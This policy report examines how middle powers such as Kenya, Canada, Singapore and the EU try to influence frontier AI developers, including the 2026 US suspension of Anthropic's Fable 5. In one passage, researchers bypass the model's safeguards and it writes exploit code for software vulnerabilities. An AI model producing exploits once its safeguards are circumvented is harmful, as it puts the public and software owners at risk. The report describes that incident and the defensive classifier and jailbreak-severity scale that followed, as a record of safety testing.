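Kenya and Nigeria are a good comparison because both are lower-middle-income African countries that named an adviser to the safety report and have no safety institute. Both also have AI bills. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that Nigeria's lower house gave four combined bills a second reading in December 2024. It finds gaps in Nigeria's main bill, which requires risk assessments but does not sort AI systems by level of risk. An earlier Kenyan bill would have created a professional society and a licensing system, but critics thought its enforcement was weak.

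Nigeria has a UN panellist, Rita Orji, a professor at Dalhousie University. Kenya has no panellist but has a seat in the network of safety institutes.

Kenya's contribution is easier to trace than Nigeria's and includes ten tasks for the network's test of AI agents. The earlier ten-language test also included Kiswahili but not Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo, three of Nigeria's largest languages. Nigeria has a larger population and economy than Kenya, so market size does not explain the difference.

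Kenya may have gained its seat because of its diplomatic ties with the United States, and its staff could then contribute because they had the seat. The American government confirmed Kenya's place three months after President Biden had made the country a major non-NATO ally. If diplomacy did secure the seat, Nigeria could set up an excellent institute and still not be admitted.

Ten tasks are a modest contribution, and another country might have written similar ones. Still, that is more than anyone can currently attribute to Nigeria through the UN panel, though the comparison is a little unfair because the panel keeps its drafting secret.

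### Canada, with a leading scientist and an institute

Canada uses both routes, so they can be compared without differences in wealth or alliances. Bengio has much more influence on the agenda than Canada's institutions do. Both the safety report and the UN panel's report emphasize the loss of human control over AI, a subject he has worked on for years. Tucker and colleagues complain that the UN report's priorities mirror the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members, and that the report does not explain how the panel chose those priorities.

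Canada's government cannot direct this influence, and Bengio is free to publish his findings even if they make Canadian policy look inadequate. He would probably have been an obvious candidate for both posts if he had worked in Paris or Boston.

The Canadian institute has contributed to the network's tests and guidance. It has had less public attention, but it acts for Canada. The government can ask it to work on a Canadian priority and send it to negotiate common guidance.

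Expertise and institutions are also connected in Canada. The federal government has funded Mila, the research institute Bengio founded in Montreal, through the national AI strategy it launched in 2017. Public research funding helped build the community around him long before the country had a safety institute. A government that wants an expert of Bengio's standing in twenty years might do better to fund doctoral students now than to open another testing office.

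Canadian policymakers do not seem to think having a famous scientist is enough. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* covers a June 2026 meeting at the British High Commission in Ottawa about the second edition of the safety report. One policy adviser said that if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". Others there wanted middle powers to work together, possibly led by Canada.

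### Germany and Singapore

Germany shows that strength in one kind of institution does not carry over to another. It is one of the leading powers in ISO, where Singapore has hardly any posts. It also has two UN panellists, but one works for Meta and the other teaches in Zurich.

The positions are reversed in the network of safety institutes, where Singapore leads much of the joint work and Germany takes part only through the EU AI Office. Germany has strong universities and research institutes, and its scientists could have helped design the network's tests, but a professor in Tübingen or Saarbrücken has no standing invitation to a meeting of government testing bodies. A government that wants such experts' help needs to give somebody the job of bringing them in, as Australia did before it had an institute.

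### Taiwan, with capacity but few seats

Taiwan has more technical capacity than most middle powers. Its leading chipmaker, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips that frontier models run on, and its digital ministry opened a centre for evaluating AI in December 2023, a month after Britain opened its institute. Yet Taiwan is absent from almost all the forums covered here. It is not a member of the UN or ISO, did not sign the summit declarations and is not in the network.

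Taiwan and Singapore are both rich Asian economies with good engineers and a public body that tests AI. Singapore can send that body's staff to international meetings, but China's opposition keeps Taiwan out of most intergovernmental organisations. Taiwan would still be excluded if it spent more on its evaluation centre.

Individual experts are more valuable to Taiwan because a Taiwanese scientist does not need diplomatic recognition to write for an international report, join an academic project or publish a test that other laboratories adopt. However, while the UN's open call accepted candidates from all countries and regions, the General Assembly had to approve the final list, which has no Taiwanese member.

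### How much can ten cases prove?

Among the ten countries, Singapore is the best-documented case of a country changing a test method, and India and Germany are the best-documented cases of influence on formal standards. South Korea, Canada and Kenya have made identifiable contributions to the network's tests or guidance. All six worked through a state agency or a national standards body. There is no equally well-documented case for Brazil, Chile, Nigeria or Taiwan in these forums.

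Countries with an institution working in a forum therefore seem to do better there, at least on the details of tests and standards. The institution does not have to be a safety institute, since India proposed its standard in 2018, seven years before it launched one. Experts appear to do at least as well as institutions at persuading governments that a risk exists.

Income could account for much of the pattern. Four of the six high-income places in the table (Singapore, South Korea, Canada and Taiwan) have a body that tests AI, compared with one of the four poorer countries (India). Rich countries can also pay for travel, research and long careers in standards work. There are two exceptions. Chile is a high-income country with neither an institute nor a seat in the network, and Kenya is a poorer country with a seat. Two exceptions are too few to separate the effect of institutions from that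 of income.

The evidence is also uneven, so some of the apparent advantage of institutions may only reflect better record-keeping. The network publishes accounts of which country led which test, and SC 42 names its convenors and some editors, whereas the UN panel's work and the safety report appear as joint texts. There is a public record when a Kenyan official writes a test question, but there would be none if a Chilean panellist rewrote an important passage.

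### What holds countries back

The experts on the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI themselves see a lack of institutions as a serious problem. They concluded that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models or take a meaningful part in governing them. Countries without their own computing or testing capacity risk losing talent and influence over standards. The panel suggested that setting up national and regional safety institutes and seconding technical staff to regulators could help.

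Countries lose trained people well before anyone joins an international panel. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42 per cent of top AI researchers move abroad. Many leading degree programmes are in the United States and Britain, and universities in poorer countries often lack computing power, up-to-date courses and specialised teachers. A student who leaves for a doctorate may find no laboratory to return to. The former IAEA official writing in Envoy describes the same cycle in nuclear science, where weak research funding and limited career prospects keep specialists from going home.

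Experts emigrate from Europe as well as Africa. The panel's Finnish member works at Cambridge and its Latvian member at Princeton. Finland has many other professors, but a country with only a handful of AI specialists may lose a large part of its expertise when one or two leave.

Basic infrastructure is another obstacle. Only 37 per cent of Africans use the internet, compared with 67 per cent of people worldwide, according to Okolo and Raji. That makes it harder to collect local data or run local tests, and the resulting models work less well in local languages. A government could solve part of this problem cheaply by renting computers abroad, but it would then depend on the owner's continued permission.

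Attention is scarce too. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue that poverty, armed conflict and weak state institutions take up much of the attention and resources of governments in the Global South. They still want these governments to take advanced AI seriously, because it could wipe out the cheap-labour advantage on which many of these countries' economies depend. A minister may find that argument more persuasive than a warning about human extinction, and it could justify hiring the same technical staff.

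AI safety researchers in Latin America complain more about the lack of permanent places to work than about a shortage of talent. A community around the University of Buenos Aires runs courses and publishes research on how to oversee and test advanced models, but much of that research comes out of short hackathons. Two of the region's best-known training programmes, one founded by Brazilians and one in Mexico City, have closed. Nearly all the money for this work comes from foreign philanthropy, which leaves it vulnerable if a single donor changes plans and can make local institutions wary of taking part.

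Latin America has research that a state institute could build on. Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil created a safety test in Portuguese and English, and found that whether a model refused a harmful request could depend heavily on which minority group the request targeted. No Latin American government belongs to the network where such a test could become part of a joint exercise. If Brazil sets up the institute it has discussed, it could offer the network this test and the researchers who created it.

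## Does institutional capacity give middle powers any hold over American and Chinese developers?

So far, middle powers' institutions have mostly changed test procedures, guidance and technical standards, which frontier developers are usually free to ignore. If Brazil brought its bilingual safety test to the network, for example, no developer would have to act on the results. Anton Leicht, the analyst who questioned the purpose of the AI summits, doubts that middle powers can achieve much more and wants AI safety advocates to stop asking them to try.

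### Leicht's argument

Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* starts from the claim that countries without frontier developers cannot constrain how others develop AI. The EU's AI Act is the leading attempt to do so, and Leicht describes it as unpopular, repeatedly delayed and based on 2023 assumptions about AI. Leicht thinks better of the safety chapter in the Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. But Leicht expects developers to get around any part of it that becomes a real burden, with help from the US government. Leicht is also unsure how much transparency Europe has gained beyond what California's Senate Bill 53 already requires.

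In Leicht's view, rules aimed at foreign companies work best the first time they are tried and while few politicians are watching. The GDPR, Europe's data-protection law, became hard to undo as companies gradually built systems to comply with it. Heads of government are now watching AI, so opponents can attack a new rule before any company has adapted to it.

Leicht also thinks that trying does harm. Safety advocates in the United States have to defend themselves against the accusation that they want to import European regulation, and a treaty is harder to get if it is advertised as a way to constrain America. In middle powers, advocates lose credibility when they ask a government to use its limited influence in Washington on a global cause. Leicht complains that many advocates have hesitated to support European computing projects because they fear adding another competitor to the AI race.

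The alternative is to prepare for models whose development a country can't affect. Criminals may target rich populations whose governments have been slow to build defences. If American AI companies take over work that Europeans now do, the US government can tax those companies and redistribute the money, while European governments have much less to tax. Countries that fall behind might also start conflicts or try to halt AI development. Leicht and Ball (2026) give the same advice more optimistically in *The Race Worth Winning*, arguing that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

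The advice about deployment does not depend on the rest of the argument, because even a government with real influence over developers would need good cyber defences and a plan for unemployment.

### The replies

Schwab and colleagues concede that a single middle power cannot write a treaty that binds frontier laboratories. However, most of the rules they mapped apply to organisations that buy, deploy or host AI, so they conclude that the twenty jurisdictions have "already made the pivot that Leicht recommends".

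That finding weakens the claim about harm, because governments that mostly regulate local banks and ministries use little of their influence to pursue a global mission. It does not show that middle powers can change a frontier model.

Schwab and colleagues also propose that countries attach legal consequences to the tests they already run, which they could do without waiting for an international agreement. A country with no power over developers could rely on Europe's by recording serious incidents under the harm categories in the EU's Code of Practice and sharing the records with the European AI Office, which has the power to act on them. The drawback is that the better-resourced partner tends to set the agenda.

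Advocates of a middle-power coalition go further. The safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI published the most drastic plan. According to Leicht, it would have middle powers threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure to force the United States to accept limits. Leicht calls the paper "admirably honest" about what real constraint would take, but thinks no government would agree to the plan because it has no way out once it begins and each member could gain a great deal by deserting the others.

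Brookings gives a more moderate answer to Leicht's warning about harm. It argues that if middle powers drop every independent project that might look anti-American, they will be left with whatever priorities Washington sets. It also notes that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. But it agrees with Leicht that regulation is a poor substitute for having something of one's own to bargain with.

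Leicht wrote before the appeal for mandatory testing in September 2026 and before the Security Council meeting where the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for common ways to measure and verify AI. Foreign demands for testing are therefore less likely to offend the companies than Leicht supposed. They could still offend the American government, which showed in June how much control it has.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

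Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the company received a US export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from using either version. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and gave no details of the security concern.

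Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It complied but objected that a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It also said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

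On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", as the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described them in a letter reported by Fortune (2026). The first partners to regain access were American organisations. Four days later the Commerce Department withdrew the controls, so exporting the models no longer required a licence, according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access returned on 1 July.

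The US lifted the controls with conditions. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

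In less than three weeks, the American government cut off a model worldwide, obtained a stricter safeguard for all the model's users and secured promises about models not yet built. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch". It is hard to find a middle power that has obtained as much from a frontier developer, even over several years.

The next suspension could be worse for foreigners. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from Americans, so Americans lost access too, and American businesses had a reason to want a quick settlement. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. If developers install such controls, a future order could cut off only foreigners, and few people in the United States would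 notice.

### Does the AI Act change the model or the paperwork?

The European Union has the largest market of any middle power and the only AI office that can restrict a frontier model. Whether this affects users elsewhere depends on what a developer has to change to sell in Europe. Schwab and colleagues summarise two opposing views.

Christoph (2026) argues that a company can comply with AI law one market at a time. The GDPR made firms rebuild their data systems, and they then had no reason to keep weaker ones for other countries. An AI developer can sell the same model in Paris and Toronto, but give the French customer a full risk assessment and the Canadian customer a much shorter document. The extra paperwork is cheap compared with training the model. Christoph acknowledges that rules for frontier models could be an exception if they require changes to the model itself and the EU specifies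 them early enough.

Iradukunda (2025) expects the Code of Practice to have a wider effect because its safety measures apply to the model and not to each product built on it. Making a separate model for every market would be expensive, so companies that sign the Code would follow it everywhere.

The answer may depend on whether a safeguard is trained into a model or added separately. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which shows that a developer can offer two levels of protection without paying for training twice. It could use the same technique to give Europeans stricter filters than everyone else. A change made during training, such as teaching the model to refuse certain requests, is harder to limit to one region. However, Anthropic put its new classifier into Fable 5 for users worldwide. Companies may prefer to run one public version even when they could offer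 several.

For now, it is safest to conclude that the AI Act changes developers' documents and may change some models. A dated case of a developer altering a model to meet the Code and releasing the altered version outside Europe would be stronger evidence. Schwab and colleagues noted in August 2026 that practical experience with the Act's rules on general-purpose models was only beginning to accumulate.

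The understaffed European AI Office also has to judge whether developers have actually reduced risk or just written a good description of doing so. Schwab and colleagues cite a warning that developers could end up leading the Code's implementation themselves.

Smaller markets might act jointly with Europe, but their laws are not yet aligned with European law. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be above the European threshold for systemic risk but below the South Korean threshold for high-performance models, so Europe and South Korea could not make the same legal demand of its developer.

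### What does a developer want from a foreign institute?

Developers benefit from independent testing. When Anthropic disputed the June directive, it pointed out that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had helped test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours. A company that uses an institute's reputation to defend its product has a reason to stay on good terms with that institute.

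But that reputation did not keep the model available. Anthropic's account of the settlement mentions tests by the American centre but describes no role for the British institute. Anthropic also promised US government evaluators earlier access to its models, staff to work beside them and a large amount of computing power. The announcement contains no similar promise to other governments, so the episode, which began with a failure in testing, strengthened the American evaluators most.

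The same announcement describes a better opportunity for middle powers. Anthropic had started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it makes possible
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily other people could find it

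A shared scale could affect when governments intervene, because the June dispute was largely about whether a minor jailbreak justified a recall. Britain's and Singapore's institutes know a lot about testing safeguards and could offer evidence on each criterion. But Anthropic invited other companies to join and did not mention foreign governments.

Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so an institute in Nairobi or Santiago can download and test a model without permission or a secrecy agreement, and publish whatever it finds. But a company that does not need the institute's cooperation or good opinion can ignore the results, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded. Middle powers therefore know more about many Chinese models than about unreleased American ones, but have no more control over them.

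### Chips and the machines that make them

Some middle powers make products that frontier developers cannot do without. Brookings lists European, Japanese and South Korean supplies of memory chips, wafers, optics and lithography systems, the machines that print circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. The Netherlands could in theory slow chip production for every American developer by refusing export licences.

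A Dutch government would find it very difficult to carry out a threat to restrict ASML's exports over a safety rule. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht calls such controls an appealing "desperation move" that may not be in the economic interest of the Netherlands or the European Union. The United States could respond by limiting access to advanced chips or cloud services, and its export rules already cover some foreign equipment that uses American technology. Middle powers in turn depend on American chips. Japan, for example, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors in its national project to build AI models for robotics.

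Most writers who recommend chokepoints want to use them to protect access to AI. Chatham House advises countries with suitable industries to make themselves indispensable in one part of the supply chain. Leicht, in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, similarly looks for sectors that stand between AI progress and its real-world effects. The research organisation Forethought suggests that democracies help the United States compete with China and ask for continued access in return. A country might well secure access this way and still have no say over how developers test their models.

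Supply-chain leverage also depends on officials who know what to ask for. Under President Biden, the United States drew up a framework that sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced chips. India was in the middle tier, and European Union members were split across tiers. Leicht found little sign that senior politicians in the affected countries noticed. The United Arab Emirates, by contrast, had money for chips and energy to run them, and negotiated an export deal that the framework would not have allowed. Leicht thinks this deal was the immediate reason the Trump administration scrapped the framework.

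The Emirati success required people who understood the chip market and could bargain on behalf of their government, and safety institutes do not usually have such people. A country that wants to protect its access may get more from five of them in its trade ministry than from five additional model testers.

### Government contracts

A government can also set conditions on what it buys. Leicht, as reported by Schwab and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds. In the first, the government asks every supplier for the same evidence, wherever the supplier built its model, as Japan does in its procurement guideline. In the second, it favours domestic suppliers, which Leicht fears could leave a country with worse technology. None of the rules in the twenty-jurisdiction mapping is of the second kind.

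Regulators can have a similar effect through the companies they already supervise. The United Arab Emirates' central bank issued guidance on AI that is not formally binding, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. In Chile, the national consumer agency recommended that businesses be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but an expert told Schwab and colleagues that chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI.

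The Chilean case is a documented change in conduct that required neither a safety institute nor a large market. But it changed how shops and banks use a model, which a developer could allow without changing the model itself. A request for stronger protection against misuse would be a harder test, because a company with hundreds of millions of users might rather lose one ministry's contract than comply.

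Developers would find it harder to refuse several governments asking for the same thing than one. Brookings wants middle powers to make binding promises to buy from one another's suppliers, which would give new companies steady customers. The European Union's defence-buying programme is a partial model. According to RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, Canada is the first country outside the Union to join, which lets Canadian firms bid for the programme's contracts. RUSI recommends that Britain and Canada also work together on deploying AI.

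A safety institute could add most to a government's existing power through procurement. A purchasing office has money to spend but usually cannot judge a developer's test results. The institute could specify what evidence developers must provide, check what they submit, and warn the office when a new version of the model needs another test.

### Could a middle power check a deal between rivals?

If the United States and China agreed to limit a dangerous kind of AI training, each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would readily admit the other's inspectors to its data centres. A third country that both trusted could do the checking, a stronger version of the broker's role that Tran describes. That country would have influence without having to threaten anyone, because both sides would need its work.

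No such agreement exists, and it is unclear who could do the job. Britain has the most experienced public testers but is one of America's closest intelligence allies. Singapore has better relations with both governments, but its institute belongs to a network that excludes China. The job would also require different skills from those of most current institutes. An inspector might have to work out what thousands of chips in a data centre have been used for, and testing a finished model would not reveal that.

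Still, middle powers have good reason to train these people before anyone asks for them. Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House (2026) think global coordination is nearly impossible now but could become possible after a crisis. The governments involved might then want inspectors within weeks. A middle power that had spent several years testing verification methods, ideally with both American and Chinese scientists, could offer them.

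### Carnegie's four scenarios

The value of all these sources of influence depends on how AI develops. Carnegie's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) sorts possible futures by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the "frontier premium", which is how far the best systems are ahead of cheaper ones such as open-source models.

Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap. The names of the other three scenarios suggest their places in the table. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence about institutions and does not come from Carnegie.

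| Scenario | Progress | Gap | What institutional capacity would be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | A secure institute might keep some access for its government, but would have little say over developers |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Good security and testing could help a country qualify for better access |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Institutes could test many models freely, but cyber defence and quick adoption would matter more |
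| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Standards bodies, regulators and public buyers would have time to act and several suppliers to choose from |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. The United States keeps its lead in chips and restricts the best models because of their military and cyber uses. Winter-Levy and colleagues expect allies to lobby for special access, particularly for government agencies. An institute with secure premises and experienced staff would be an obvious candidate, but the US government would set the terms.

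A small gap between the leading model and its rivals would help middle powers much more. If five companies sold similar models, a government could refuse one whose developer would not submit to testing and lose very little. If only one company had a model good enough to defend the country's power grid, refusing it could be dangerous. Institutions are therefore likely to have the most influence over developers when no model is far ahead of the others, which is also when there is less reason to worry about any one of them.

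The evidence on the present gap is mixed. In June, several cheaper models, one of them Chinese, matched Fable 5 on the tasks that had alarmed the American government. But Anthropic maintained that Mythos 5 was still better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Less than two weeks before the directive, Anthropic had announced that it was extending Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries, which already looked like tiered access.

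Winter-Levy and colleagues consider supply-chain leverage useful in almost every scenario and most useful in the dangerous ones. Where the right choice is unclear, they advise governments to keep their options open and gather information. A testing institute is well suited to gathering that information. By running the same tests on closed and open models every few months, it could tell ministers whether the gap between them was growing and which of the four futures was becoming more likely. The country would benefit from this even if developers ignored the institute.

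### Plans for a coalition

Brookings and Chatham House both want middle powers to cooperate, but their proposals have different starting points. Brookings builds its plan around the industries of Japan, South Korea and Europe. Under its approach, called "modular sovereignty", countries would share the parts of AI that require scale and keep control over how they use the results. For example, they might share large training runs, computing centres, testing and some datasets, while each country developed its own applications for hospitals or railways.

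The plan concentrates on robotics and industrial AI, especially for power grids, ports, health care and other services where buyers care who controls the supplier. Brookings does not expect the group to match American or Chinese companies in general-purpose models. Even so, it estimates that the plan would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national sources could provide tens of billions. Five American companies are likely to spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone.

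Chatham House's October article argues that Britain should lead because other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) had drawn a similar lesson from earlier cyber crises, which countries handled better when they worked together. A British-led group could begin with diplomats and the staff of existing institutes, so it would be far cheaper and quicker to start than Brookings' industrial plan. But it would give its members little protection if Washington cut off a model again. Brookings' plan would protect them more, provided that someone paid for it and the members stayed together for years.

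Both approaches must take account of American objections. When Liz Kendall announced in April that Britain would work with other middle powers on AI security, she added that this should not weaken its relationship with the United States. Reuters noted that the five American companies with the largest data centres control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The draft State Department letter warning against "duplicative initiatives" was addressed to 35 governments, a wider group than the members of Pax Silica. Brookings advises a coalition to prepare for pressure by stockpiling chips, using several suppliers and keeping open models as a fallback.

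The agreements reached by early December 2026 are much smaller than either plan. About 30 countries have signed the appeal for mandatory testing, but it does not commit them to refuse untested models. Britain and Norway have a non-binding agreement to share testing methods. Singapore has proposed a pilot scheme for reporting incidents. Pax Silica is larger and has money and supply chains behind it, but the United States leads it.

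As a modest next step, a few of these governments, such as Britain, Canada, France and Germany, could put the same evidence requirement into their public contracts for AI. They could do this without building a frontier model or threatening anyone's chip supply. Their institutes could agree on the tests, and each government would still decide what to buy. If a developer then changed a model to win the contracts and sold the changed version elsewhere, that would be the kind of evidence Leicht's critics now lack.
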